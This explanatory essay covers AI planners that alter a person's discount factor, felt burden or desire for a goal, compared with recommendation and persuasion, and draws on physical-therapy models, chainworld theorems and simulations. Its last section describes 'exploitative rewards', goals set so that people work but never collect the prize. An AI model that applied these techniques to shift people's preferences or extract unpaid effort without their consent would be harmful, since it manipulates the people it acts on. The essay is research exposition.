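# AI planners that change a person's preferences or decision parameters, compared with recommendation and persuasion

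## What does it mean for an AI to change how a person decides?

An AI system can influence a person's choices by selecting the options they see, which is recommendation, or by supplying information or arguments, which is persuasion. It can also change how the person weighs the options, such as how heavily they discount the future, how burdensome a task feels, or how much they want the result. An AI that plans actions to alter these weights is a parameter-changing planner. For example, a physical therapy app could offer a shorter routine, tell the patient how often the routine succeeds, or guide the patient through a mental exercise that makes a healed shoulder next spring feel closer.

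Kanwal and Tran observe in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that most research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want, treats human preferences as fixed targets to infer and satisfy. But they cite evidence that preferences shift with age, hunger, scarcity, and choice itself, since people often value an option more after picking it. A planner that changes a person's preferences or discounting needs a model of the person that represents both as variables. The usual model is the Markov decision process.

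### The person as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice. At each step, a decision-maker is in some state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each new state from a given state and action. The process is called Markov because the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is a standard account.

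*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) uses physical therapy for an injured shoulder as its running example. The state is the current strength of the joint, and the patient's two actions are doing the exercises and skipping them. The transition probabilities include the chance that a session brings progress and the chance that a skipped session loses some. A healed shoulder carries a positive reward. Each session carries a negative reward, called the burden, which a person feels immediately when doing the behaviour that leads to their goal.

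A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the decision-maker can expect from that state onward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and if γ is close to 1, distant rewards count almost in full. Sutton and Barto count delay from the first reward after an action, so a reward k steps ahead has weight γ^(k−1). Research on human discounting commonly gives a reward after t steps the weight γ^t.

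A human MDP is an MDP that an AI uses to model how a particular person decides. The person's decision parameters are the quantities in it that help determine the choice, such as the discount factor γ and the burden. Nofshin and colleagues assume that people know their own MDP subconsciously and choose optimally within it. On this assumption, a patient skips therapy because their γ is so low, or the burden so heavy, that skipping is the best policy given those parameters. Better reasoning would not help such a patient, so the AI in Nofshin and colleagues' framework, Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning, tries to change the parameters.

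The AI then has an MDP of its own, with the person inside its environment. Sutton and Barto treat whatever a decision-maker cannot change at will as part of its environment, including the way its rewards arise. A patient cannot simply decide to find the exercises pleasant, so their unpleasantness is part of the patient's environment. It is also part of the environment of an AI that acts on the patient, and the AI's actions may change it.

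### Three ways to discount the future

A discount function gives the weight of a reward at each delay t. The exponential function, γ^t, reduces the weight by the same fraction at every step. In the hyperbolic function, 1/(1+kt), a larger k means more short-sighted choices. With k = 1, the weights at delays 0 to 3 are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so they fall steeply at first and then more slowly.

The quasi-hyperbolic function gives an immediate reward its full weight and a reward at any later time t a weight of βδ^t. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima (2026) describe β as present bias, a single discount on everything that is not immediate, and δ as long-term patience. They cite estimates of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for β and 0.90 to 0.99 for δ. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, a reward loses about a third of its value when it moves from today to tomorrow, then 5% of its remaining value with each further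 day.

The shape of the discount curve determines whether a person will stick to a plan. Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and can have 10 now or 15 in two days. The 15 is worth 15/3 = 5 today, so they take the 10. If both rewards are ten days further off, the 10 is worth 10/11 = 0.91 and the 15 is worth 15/13 = 1.15, so they prefer to wait for the 15. But once the ten days have passed, they face the original choice and take the 10, which is called preference reversal. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting also produces it. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the person takes the 10 at the short delay, when the 15 is worth only 9.5, but prefers the 15 at the long delay, when it is worth 5.7 and the 10 is worth 4.2.

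An exponential discounter never reverses their choice as time passes, because the 15 is always worth 1.5 × γ² times as much as the 10. A person with γ above about 0.82 always waits, and a person with a lower γ never does. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a proof that exponential discounting is the only form with this consistency. They also give an example of how inconsistency makes it hard to say what a person prefers. The rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for enjoying the result one step after that. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so it looks worth starting. At the gym, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better. A person who sticks to the original plan exercises, one who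 re-decides at each step buys the membership and goes home, and one who foresees going home never buys it. Skalse and Abate conclude that no single policy is clearly best for such a person.

Behavioural research favours the hyperbolic function, yet AI researchers mostly model people as exponential discounters. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) explains that most planning methods depend on the Bellman equation, which holds for exponential discounting but not for the other functions. The equation states that the value of a state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows.

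A low γ can also be a sensible response to risk. If a promised reward has a constant chance of disappearing at each step, and γ is the chance that it survives one step, then the chance that it is still there after t steps is γ^t. Moore and colleagues also recount a 1998 proof by Sozou that the hyperbolic function arises when the size of this hazard is uncertain in a particular way. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, argue that hazard is the most important source of discounting across biology, economics and psychology, and that present-oriented behaviour is rational when hazard is high. But they note that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in humans and animals, so some impatience has no obvious justification of this kind.

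### One choice, four levers

Suppose a person can take a distraction worth 0.25 now or pursue a goal worth 1 that arrives after three steps. Their discount factor γ is 0.7, and they believe the pursuit has a 0.6 chance of success. If we ignore burden for the moment, the goal is worth 0.7³ × 0.6 ≈ 0.206 to them now. That is less than 0.25, so they take the distraction.

An AI could raise the person's discount factor. Any γ above about 0.75 would be enough for the person to pursue the goal. At γ = 0.8, for example, the goal is worth 0.512 × 0.6 = 0.307. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an app might do this with episodic future thinking, a guided activity in which people imagine a future event as if it were happening now.

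The AI could instead raise the reward that the person attaches to the goal from 1 to 1.5, which makes the goal worth 0.309. The calculation is the same whether the AI improves the outcome by adding a payment or changes only the person, by making them want the same outcome more.

A recommender would leave the person's parameters unchanged and look for a better option. Suppose it finds a programme that reaches the same goal one step sooner. Two steps of delay give 0.49 × 0.6 = 0.294, and the person signs up.

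A persuader would try to change how likely the person thinks success is. If the true chance is 0.9 and the person comes to believe it, the goal is worth 0.343 × 0.9 = 0.309 to them. Their impatience and their desire for the goal don't change, and neither does the programme.

Most of these moves fit an existing scheme in economics. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, traces behaviour to preferences, technology and information, and concludes that it can be influenced by offering incentives, making an outcome easier to achieve, or providing information. A cash bonus for finishing is an incentive, the shorter programme makes the goal easier to achieve, and the corrected chance is information. Raising γ fits this scheme badly because an incentive changes which action a person prefers by changing the action's consequences, whereas a higher γ changes how the person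 values the same consequences.

Burden can keep a higher γ from changing the person's choice, so a planner may succeed only if it can also lower the burden. Suppose each of the three steps before the goal carries a burden of 0.05, whether or not the pursuit succeeds. Raising γ to 0.8 now brings the goal's net worth to only 0.185, and the person stays with the distraction. If the AI also lowers the felt burden to 0.02 a step, the net worth rises to 0.258 and the person chooses the goal.

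In all four cases of the example without burden, an observer sees that the person used to take the distraction and now pursues the goal. The behaviour does not show which lever the AI used. Any attempt to infer a person's parameters from their choices faces the same ambiguity. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a person who discounts steeply and a person who sees little reward in the goal will both avoid it. Tannira and Bettencourt similarly find that a reward that grows more slowly with waiting has the same observable effect as faster discounting.

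Observing more choices can narrow the possibilities, and Nofshin proposes combining observations from several environments to do this. In the example, an observer could double the goal's delay to six steps and cut the distraction's value to 0.12. The person whose γ rose to 0.8 values the goal at 0.157 and still pursues it. The others, whose γ is 0.7, take the distraction, because the goal is worth only 0.106 to the person whose reward rose or whose belief changed, and 0.101 to the person whose programme is one step shorter. The raised reward and the corrected belief remain indistinguishable at every delay, because 1.5 × 0.6 and 1 × 0.9 both equal 0.9. To separate them, an observer could guarantee success after three steps and offer a distraction worth 0.4. The person whose reward rose would then value the goal at 0.515 and pursue it, while the person whose belief changed would value it at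 0.343 and take the distraction.

Whether the intervention helped also depends on which lever the AI used. Suppose the person's γ of 0.7 was accurate because the programme had a 30% chance of closing at each step, and suppose 0.6 was the correct chance of success if it stayed open. The goal was then worth 0.206, and an AI that raised γ to 0.8 led the person to give up a guaranteed 0.25 for it. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that people benefit from reducing discounting that is merely psychological, while discounting that reflects real hazards may call for a change in policy or institutions.

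### How the three systems differ

In Nofshin and colleagues' model, the planner receives a reward when the person reaches the goal, a penalty when the person disengages, and a smaller penalty each time it intervenes. The model assumes that the person perceives the available actions and the transition probabilities correctly, so the AI has no false beliefs to correct. Moore and colleagues also judge a planner by how often it fails to intervene when the person needs it, which they regard as the more harmful error, and how often it intervenes needlessly, which annoys the person.

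Recommenders are usually designed to increase engagement. According to documentation from the social network X, its feed uses a model to predict how likely a user is to engage with each post, then ranks posts by a weighted combination of those predictions. Social Media Today, a trade publication, reports that part of this system bases its predictions on the last 128 posts the user engaged with, and that the ranking takes likes, replies and reposts into account. Such a system tries to predict the user's tastes. It may also change them over time, but the ranking score has no term for that change.

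Formal work on persuasion usually starts from Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses what information a rational receiver gets. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) takes the receiver's preferences and initial beliefs as given. The sender's payoff depends on what the receiver does and on the true state of the world, and it need not match the receiver's interest. Experiments with people often measure the change in belief directly. For example, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) examined how the detail and confidence of an AI's answers affect what stance users take and how strongly they hold it.

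| | Parameter-changing planner | Recommender | Persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The person's discount factor, felt burden or reward | The options the person sees and their order | The person's beliefs |
| What it holds fixed | The available actions, the transition probabilities and the person's beliefs about them | The person's decision parameters, as estimated from past behaviour | The person's preferences and available actions |
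| Usual objective | Get the person to the goal without disengagement and with few interventions | Maximise predicted engagement | Obtain the action that the sender prefers |
| Usual measure of success | Goals reached, needed interventions missed, needless interventions made | Likes, replies, reposts and other engagement | Change in the stance and strength of beliefs, or in the action taken |

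## How does a planner choose when to change a person's discounting or burden?

An app that can make a patient less short-sighted, or make the exercises feel lighter, still has to choose which days to do it. In Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning (BMRL), Nofshin and colleagues treat this choice as a planning problem. They designed the framework for "frictionful" tasks, such as physical therapy, taking medication on schedule or finishing an online course, which take long effort and bring little pleasure along the way.

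### The person's MDP and the AI's

The human MDP in BMRL contains two states that a person can enter but never leave. They enter the goal state when they get what they set out to get, such as a healed shoulder, and the disengagement state when they give up therapy. Nofshin and colleagues call a human MDP maladapted if even the best policy under it never leads to the person's stated goal. They cite research that links steep discounting to heavy drinking, and miscalibrated rewards to unhealthy eating. They argue that a person who plans perfectly under such an MDP may still need help, because they may be unaware of the parameter that holds them back or unable to change it.

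The AI has its own MDP. At each step it observes where the person stands and what they last did, then raises their discount factor, reduces their burden, or does nothing. It cannot make both changes in the same step. Nofshin and colleagues leave the content of an intervention to specialists in the field, who might reduce the burden with a badge, an encouraging message or cash. The model represents all three the same way, as an addition to the reward for doing a session.

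The AI's designers choose its rewards. In the simulations, the AI received +1 when the person reached the goal, −50 when the person disengaged, −1 for a step with an intervention and −0.5 for any other step. The AI therefore acts mainly to prevent quitting, since the penalty for one disengagement equals the penalty for fifty steps with an intervention. The AI's discount factor was 0.99, so it discounted future rewards less than nearly all the people it acted on.

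An earlier version of the framework, described in *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2022), gave the app +1 whenever the user exercised and −1 whenever they did not, with no penalty for intervening. The app therefore lost no reward by intervening on days when the user would have exercised anyway.

The AI's transition probabilities combine the patient's policy with the environment. The policy gives the chance that the patient exercises today, given their progress so far and what the AI has just done. The environment gives the chance that the shoulder improves, given whether the patient exercised. In Moore and colleagues' model, the intervention affects the patient's action, which then affects the next state. An intervention can therefore make a session more likely but not more effective.

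The AI is initially given the possible states and actions and its own rewards. It has to use the person's behavior to infer their rewards, their discount factor, and how likely a session is to bring progress.

### What the framework assumes about the person

Each intervention lasts one step. If a guided exercise raises γ from 0.5 to 0.7 on Monday, γ is 0.5 again on Tuesday. But on Monday the patient plans as if 0.7 were permanent, so working toward the goal looks better to them that day. Because each effect lasts only one step, the AI doesn't have to track hidden after-effects of earlier interventions. The one-step assumption also leaves out habituation, the tendency of repeated interventions to lose their force, which Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge is well documented in digital health.

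The framework also assumes that people plan optimally. If someone skipped sessions because they planned poorly, the AI could mistake this for a low γ. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), which studies chess, does not assume that people play optimally. It uses models of behaviour learned from data and chooses interventions based on how a person is likely to play afterwards.

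The model also assumes that the person does not learn, so it cannot represent a patient who finds after a week that the exercises hurt less than they feared. If the person did learn, the AI and the person would each be adapting to the other, which is a much harder problem to solve.

The 2024 framework also assumes that the person's beliefs about the environment are accurate. In the 2022 version, Shin and colleagues let a user's believed chance of progress differ from the true one, and one of the app's interventions raised that belief by showing graphs of the user's progress. The 2024 framework drops this persuasive intervention and leaves it to future work. It also assumes exponential discounting, a simplification that Moore and colleagues later studied.

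### A chain of progress

To plan, the AI needs a specific human MDP. Nofshin and colleagues propose the chainworld, a chain of states that runs from no progress to the goal. At each step the person either does the session or skips it. Doing the session carries a burden B and moves the person one state forward with probability p. Skipping has no immediate penalty, but the person may slide back one state, with probability ℓ and penalty L, or disengage, with probability q. The probability of disengaging may be higher in the first state, where it is q₀. Reaching the goal gives a reward G. Disengaging gives a reward D, which is also positive because quitting brings relief and free time.

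In this model a person who finds it worthwhile to act in one state also finds it worthwhile in every state nearer the goal. The best policy is therefore to keep going or to keep skipping, and the person compares the value of the two. With d steps left, pursuing the goal is worth

V(pursue) = G·m^d − B·(1 − m^d)/(1 − γ), where m = γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The term G·m^d is the discounted value of the goal, and the part after the minus sign is the sum of the discounted burdens along the way. Here m is the average discount for moving one state along the chain. If every session succeeds, m equals γ. If γ is 0.5 and only half the sessions succeed, m falls to 1/3, so the person discounts the goal as if it were farther away.

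For a person who is n steps from the start, giving up is worth

V(give up) = D·m₀·w^n + (γqD − ℓL)·(1 − w^n)/(1 − γ(1 − q)),

where m₀ = γq₀/(1 − γ(1 − q₀)) and w = γℓ/(1 − γ(1 − q − ℓ)).

The term D·m₀·w^n covers the case where the person slides back to the first state and quits there. The rest of the expression covers quitting before that point and the progress lost along the way. If the person cannot lose progress, ℓ and w are 0, and the value of giving up anywhere beyond the first state is γqD/(1 − γ(1 − q)).

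These formulas give the person's behaviour exactly, without a search through possible policies. A behavioural scientist can also see from them what each parameter does. Nofshin and colleagues point out that the formulas suggest other interventions, such as raising the goal's value or stressing the consequences of quitting.

### A patient three steps from recovery

For example, a patient beyond the first state makes progress in every session and loses none by skipping. The goal is worth 10, each session has a burden of 1, and γ is 0.5. Skipping carries a 0.5 chance of disengaging, which is worth 1. Giving up is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33.

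With two steps left, the goal is worth 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and the burdens total 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Pursuing the goal is worth 1.0, so the patient exercises without help. With three steps left, the goal is worth 1.25 and the burdens total 1.75. Pursuing the goal is now worth −0.5, so the patient skips the exercise.

The AI could raise γ to 0.7 or cut the burden to 0.5:

| Steps left | Pursuit, no intervention | Pursuit, γ raised to 0.7 | Pursuit, burden cut to 0.5 |
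|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.20 | 1.75 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −1.25 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| Value of giving up | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

When the patient is three steps from the goal, either intervention changes their choice. The higher γ does so by a wide margin, even though it also raises the value of giving up, since the relief of quitting also comes in the future. The lighter burden is barely enough, and a burden above about 0.52 would not have changed the choice. The patient then moves to two steps from the goal, where they need no more help.

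At four steps, neither intervention is enough on its own. Both together would be, because pursuit is worth 1.13 and giving up is worth 0.54 when γ is 0.7 and the burden is 0.5. But the AI can take only one action per step, so it cannot get this patient to pursue the goal.

The result also depends on the environment. If only half the sessions brought progress, pursuing the goal from two steps away would be worth −0.67, and the patient would act unaided only at the last step. A risk of sliding back helps the patient by making giving up less attractive. A 0.2 chance of losing a step, with a penalty of 1, lowers the value of giving up from 0.33 to about 0.07 for anyone at least two steps from the start.

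### Three windows

Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best AI policy has the same form for every chainworld, which they call a three-window policy. Far from the goal, no available intervention can get the person to act, so the AI does nothing. In the middle window, the person acts only with help, so the AI intervenes. Near the goal, the person acts unaided, so the AI again does nothing. Any window may be empty, and the middle one is always empty if the interventions have no effect.

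The proof uses the person's threshold, the point on the chain beyond which they pursue the goal. This threshold depends on the AI's action, and an effective intervention moves it behind the person's current position. In the example, the person pursues the goal from two steps away or closer when the AI does nothing, and from three steps away or closer under either intervention. The AI would incur a penalty without changing the person's behavior if it intervened where the threshold stayed ahead of them or where they were going to act anyway. When both interventions would work, the AI uses the one with the smaller penalty.

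The window can fall in different places for equally short-sighted people. Nofshin and colleagues compare two people with γ = 0.1 on a chain with five states before the goal. When the burden is 2, the AI intervenes only in the last of these states, by raising γ. When the burden is 0.3, the AI reduces the burden in the first two states, can use either intervention in the next two, and does not intervene in the last.

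Shin and colleagues explain that reducing burden can help people who are further from their goal than raising γ can, because γ cannot exceed 1 while burden has no such limit. In the example above, even a patient with γ close to 1 would give up if nine or more sessions remained, because the total burden would cancel out the value of the goal. An intervention that made the sessions pleasant would work however many remained. A pleasure of about 0.17 per session would be enough for the patient with γ = 0.5, who would then exercise for enjoyment whether or not the shoulder healed.

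The app in Shin and colleagues' model reduced the burden, or made quitting look worse, when the user was far from the goal. When the user was close, it changed the discount factor γ or the user's belief in progress. It raised γ for short-sighted users and belief for underconfident ones. It also raised γ for overconfident users, because they already believed that the sessions would work and more confidence would have added little. The choice also depends on how strongly a person responds to each change. At one point on the chain, an underconfident user would exercise if the app achieved 75% of the largest possible rise in belief, while a change to burden would need nearly its full effect.

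### When helping costs too much

An AI may do better by not intervening, even when intervening would work. Suppose that the AI in the example can raise γ to 0.8, which is enough to move the patient at four steps as well as at three. Each effect lasts one step, so a patient at four steps needs two interventions in a row, and a patient at three steps needs one. Suppose also that the AI gains 10 from a recovery, loses 2 from a disengagement and loses 8 per intervention. If we ignore its slight discounting, helping from three steps away yields 10 − 8 = 2, which is better than the −2 from a disengagement. Helping from four steps away yields 10 − 16 = −6, which is worse than −2, so the AI does nothing.

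Nofshin and colleagues call the point where this balance tips the AI threshold. They describe an AI with high costs as waiting until the person is closer to the goal. In the chainworld, though, a person who skips never gets closer and instead stays in place, slides back or disengages. A patient left alone at four steps will therefore eventually quit, so the AI threshold in effect determines which people the AI gives up on. Someone who occasionally exercises even when their own calculation favors skipping could still get close enough for the AI to intervene, but the theorem assumes that people choose optimally.

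This would seldom happen with the rewards used in the simulations, because the AI would intervene dozens of times to avoid a single disengagement. A developer who set a larger penalty for intervening would be deciding, perhaps without noticing, how far from recovery a patient can be and still get help.

In the same example, habituation could keep the patient from reaching the goal. The patient needs γ to rise by about 0.27 at four steps from the goal, by about 0.13 at three, and not at all at two. An intervention that lost half its force after one use would still get the patient to the goal. One that lost two thirds would leave them stuck three steps away, having already borne the burden of one session.

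### When a simple model still gives the right plan

The chainworld is a crude model of a patient, but Nofshin and colleagues argue that a simplified model can be enough for the AI to find the right plan. They call two human MDPs AI-equivalent if the best AI policy is the same for both, once every state and action in one is matched to one in the other. Earlier definitions of equivalence between MDPs require matching rewards and transitions, or at least matching optimal values. AI equivalence is looser and does not even require the two people to behave alike. For example, the AI may do nothing when either person is far from the goal, because one cannot be helped there and the other needs no help.

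Every chainworld leads to a three-window policy. A further theorem proves the converse, that if a person's best AI policy has three windows, some chainworld produces the same policy, however complicated the person is. An AI can therefore plan with that simpler chainworld and still find the best policy.

The proof constructs a chainworld in which every session succeeds and the person never quits or slides back, and shows that its parameters can put the person's thresholds anywhere. With γ = 0.5 and a burden of 1, the goal must be worth more than 2 for the person to act from one step away, more than 6 from two steps and more than 14 from three. If the goal is worth between 6 and 14, the person therefore starts acting two steps away. The strengths of the two interventions can be tuned in the same way to set the thresholds that apply when the AI intervenes.

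Nofshin and colleagues identify several kinds of more realistic people that the chainworld can stand in for:

- People whose motivation grows as they near the goal, for example because they become less likely to quit. Psychologists call this pattern the goal-gradient hypothesis.
- People whose progress has several dimensions, such as joint strength and the ability to do daily tasks, provided that these reduce to a single distance. All the shortest routes from disengagement to the goal must have the same length.
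- People who may drop out for any of several sudden reasons, such as a new injury. A related proof covers a patient who builds up fatigue and can take a rest day, in a version where nothing is left to chance.
- People on whom the interventions backfire. The best policy is never to intervene, exactly as if the interventions had no effect.

Some plausible people fall outside the class. For example, a patient might badly want to drive again, which takes half the recovery that a full return to sport does. They might need help to start their exercises, continue unaided as they get close to driving, and need help again once they can drive. The best AI policy for this patient intervenes in two separate stretches, and no chainworld has a best policy of that form.

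The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable chainworld exists, and the AI still has to find it from a short record of one person's behaviour. The match concerns only the AI's policy, and very different parameters can lead to the same plan, so a plan that works is little evidence that the fitted γ is the person's own. This makes the framework less useful for one purpose Nofshin and colleagues have in mind, which is to let behavioural scientists inspect the fitted parameters and learn why a person skips therapy.

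### Tests on simulated people

Nofshin and colleagues tested the planner in simulations of 200 trials, each with 15 episodes. Every trial had a new simulated person with randomly drawn parameters: a discount factor between 0.01 and 0.99, a burden between 0.2 and 1, and a goal worth between 5 and 15. An intervention raised the discount factor by 0.3 or cut the burden by 0.4. The AI was given none of these numbers. It drew many random settings of the chainworld's parameters, kept the one that best explained the observed behaviour, and used it to plan.

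The paper compared this planner with five alternatives. A model-free learner estimated the value of each intervention directly by trial and error. A model-based learner estimated a full table of transition probabilities, with no theory of how people decide. A third planner always raised γ, a fourth always cut the burden, and the last acted at random. An oracle with access to the truth about the person showed the best achievable result.

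When the simulated people were chainworlds, the chainworld planner matched the oracle in fewer episodes than any alternative. The model-free learner needed at least 100 episodes to do better than chance. Speed matters because an app may get only tens or hundreds of interactions with a person, while comparable methods in robotics use thousands.

The chainworld planner's advantage grew when people's environments were two-dimensional grids that reduce to a chain. As the grid expanded from 18 states to 70, the planner still had the same eleven parameters to learn, while the model-based learner had a larger table to fill. After 15 episodes, the model-based learner did no better than chance and worse than the two fixed policies.

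The twelve harder tests used people who broke the planner's assumptions. In nine, one parameter varied from step to step, as it might with a person's mood. In one, people sometimes chose the worse action, and in the other two, the grid no longer reduced to a chain. Nofshin and colleagues ran each test with a low and a high level of error and recorded the AI's reward in the sixth episode. The table shows six of the twelve tests, and rewards closer to zero are better.

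| How people differed from the planner's model | Low error: chainworld | Low error: best alternative | High error: chainworld | High error: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the goal varies | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| Discount factor varies | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Burden varies | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| People sometimes choose the worse action | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
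| Distance to disengagement is wrong | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| Distance to the goal is wrong | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

Nofshin and colleagues count nine wins out of twelve for the chainworld planner at the low level of error, although the average rewards they report put it ahead in ten, mostly by a large margin. At the high level, its average was ahead in seven, in some by very little. It was clearly worse than the best alternative only when it had the wrong distance to the goal.

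That failure affects how a developer should measure progress. When a patient's condition does not reduce to one dimension, the developer has to choose between tracking how far the patient is from recovery and how close they are to quitting. At the low level of error, the planner that tracked recovery correctly still beat every alternative, while the planner that tracked quitting correctly lost to at least one of them. A planner that misjudges the distance to the goal looks for all three windows in the wrong places. It may then give interventions to someone who cannot yet respond and withhold them from someone who could.

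Every method had difficulty when burden varied, and even the oracle earned much less. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that an app should model burden especially well, for instance by tracking mood. Part of this result comes from the test's design. At the low level, each reward parameter could move by up to 0.5 in either direction, which is small for a goal worth 5 to 15 but enough to double a burden of 0.5 or remove it. The worth of disengaging is a fairer comparison because it ranged only from 0 to 1, and the planner kept a clear lead when it varied at the low level. The formulas suggest why burden is harder. For the patient three steps from recovery, a change of 0.5 in burden changes the value of pursuit by 0.88, while the same change in the worth of disengaging changes the value of giving up by only 0.17.

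Each test broke only one assumption, so the results do not show how errors combine. A real patient might have varying moods, choose inconsistently and make progress that is hard to measure, all at once. The experiments also gave the AI a mapping from a person's condition to a place on the chain. In practice, a physiotherapist would have to supply that mapping or the AI would have to learn it.

The main results also leave out every simulated person who could not reach the goal even under the oracle's policy, such as those with a burden too heavy for any intervention to overcome. Nofshin and colleagues say this reduces noise and does not change how the methods rank. The reported rewards therefore describe only people who could be helped. A clinic could not screen its patients this way because it would have no oracle, so some patients would receive interventions that could never work while the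 AI was still learning about them. No real people took part in these tests, but Nofshin reported in 2025 that a first study of the framework with people, who were learning a language, was still under way.

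## How does this differ from designing rewards around a person's biases?

Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning treats a patient's low discount factor as something to raise. Many other planners leave the person's discounting unchanged and adjust the goal, the deadline, or the size and timing of the rewards. The designer predicts how a biased person will respond to each arrangement and picks the one that brings the desired result.

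Nudging is closely related to designing rewards around a person's biases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) credits Thaler and Sunstein with the term "choice architecture", meaning the design of the setting in which people decide. A nudge is any part of that design that changes behaviour without removing options or altering incentives. For example, automatic enrolment in US retirement plans raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. Effects that large may be unusual. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that corrected for publication bias and put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero. Planners that set goals and payments go further than nudges because they alter incentives.

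### A task with a deadline

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a task as a map of steps leading to a goal. At each point the person picks the route that seems to take the least effort, but they give too much weight to the effort of the next step. The person is also naive, meaning they do not foresee making the same misjudgement at later steps.

Akagi and Kurashima replace the map with a single quantity, progress, which makes the person's behaviour easy to calculate. The person has T steps in which to reach a goal θ, such as 30 hours of exercise in a month, and receives a reward R just after the deadline if they succeed. Making progress Δ in one step takes Δ^α units of effort. Because α is greater than 1, cramming takes more effort than spreading the work out. If α is 2, doing twice as much in one step takes four times the effort.

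At each step t, the person looks at every way of finishing and adds up the costs with quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

perceived cost = today's effort + β × (δ × tomorrow's effort + δ² × the next day's effort + …) − βδ^(T−t+1) × R.

They choose the plan with the lowest perceived cost, carry out today's part of it, and recalculate the next day. If every plan that reaches the goal has a perceived cost above zero, they do nothing and never resume.

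Akagi and Kurashima prove that this behaviour follows a formula. When α is 2, progress after t steps is

x_t = θ × (1 − p₁p₂…p_t), where p_t = S_t/(S_t + βδ^(T−t+1)) and S_t = δ + δ² + … + δ^(T−t).

Here p_t is the share of the remaining work that the person leaves for later at step t. For other values of α, the same formula holds with β and δ each raised to the power 1/(α−1). The person abandons the task after the first t steps for which

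(p₁p₂…p_t)²/(S_(t+1) + βδ^(T−t)) > R/θ².

If this already holds at t = 0, where the product counts as 1, they never start.

Suppose a person has three days to do some work for a reward of 1, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. They do 20% of the work on the first day and a third of the remainder on the second, which leaves more than half for the last day. On any day before the payment, they value the reward at 0.5.

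| | Goal of 1.3 | Goal of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: progress made | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Day 1: effort of finishing, as it looks that day | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Day 2: progress made | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Day 2: effort of finishing, as it looks that day | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Day 3: progress still needed | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Day 3: effort of finishing, as it looks that day | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Outcome | Finishes and receives 1 | Quits at 0.65 and receives nothing |

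The goal of 1.4 was worth finishing, since an even pace would have taken 0.65 of effort in total for a reward of 1. On the first day, the person planned to do 0.28 that day and 0.56 on each of the next two days. On the second day, they still counted the third day's effort at only half, so they did 0.37 and left the rest. On the third day, they counted that effort in full and it outweighed the reward, so they quit, having put in 0.22 of effort for no reward.

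With these parameters, the person finishes any goal up to about 1.33, starts but abandons goals between 1.33 and 1.58, and never starts higher ones. Someone with β above about 0.6 would have no middle range, because they would finish every goal they started. An exponential discounter never quits midway either, however low their δ. But once a person has some present bias, a lower δ makes quitting more likely. A low α does too, because cramming then takes little extra effort, which makes it tempting to plan on catching up at the end.

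### Rewards that people work for but never receive

A designer who wants progress can gain from setting a goal that the person will abandon. Akagi and Kurashima call the prize for such a goal an exploitative reward. The person works for the announced prize but never earns it.

In the three-day task, setting an unreachable goal does not maximise progress. The person makes 0.71 of progress with the best unreachable goal, about 1.53, and 1.33 with the best reachable one. An unreachable goal can produce more progress when the task is longer and the present bias is stronger. With 100 steps, β = 0.2 and δ = 1, the person makes 1.22 of progress with the best reachable goal. With an unreachable goal of about 4.5, they make 1.88 before quitting with seven steps left.

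Akagi and Kurashima find that exploitative rewards work best when β is small and δ is large. A small β makes the person put off most of the work while still doing a little each day, and a large δ keeps the distant reward attractive. A designer who measured only a person's general impatience could not tell whether a difficult goal would motivate or exploit them.

These comparisons count only progress, and a designer who also counts the payment has a stronger motive to exploit the person. In the three-day task, the designer pays nothing for progress of 0.71 but pays 1 for progress of 1.33. The comparisons also hold the announced reward fixed, but a designer who never has to pay can promise any amount the person will believe. When α is 2, progress grows with the square root of the announced reward, so a promise of 4 would produce 1.43 of unpaid progress in three days, more than an honest reward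 of 1 can produce.

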